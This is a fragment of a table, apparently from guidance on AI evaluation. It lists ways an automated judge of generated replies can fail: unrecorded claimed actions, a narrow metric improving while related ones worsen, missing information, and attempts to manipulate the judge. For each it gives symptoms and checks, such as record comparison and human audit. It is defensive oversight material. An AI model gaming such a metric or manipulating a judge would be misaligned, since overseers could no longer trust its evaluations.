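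| The reply makes a claim about the outside world | It reports an action, but the judge has no record of it | Payment, order or delivery records |
| The outside measure is too narrow | One number improves while related ones get worse | A second record, and people who review the changes behind the gain |
| The judge lacks information that was hidden | Many "cannot tell" verdicts, or passed replies that the generator had doubts about | The original records, then a person |
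| Someone tries to manipulate the judge | A reply passes although it contradicts the records | Code that compares facts, and a human audit of passed replies |
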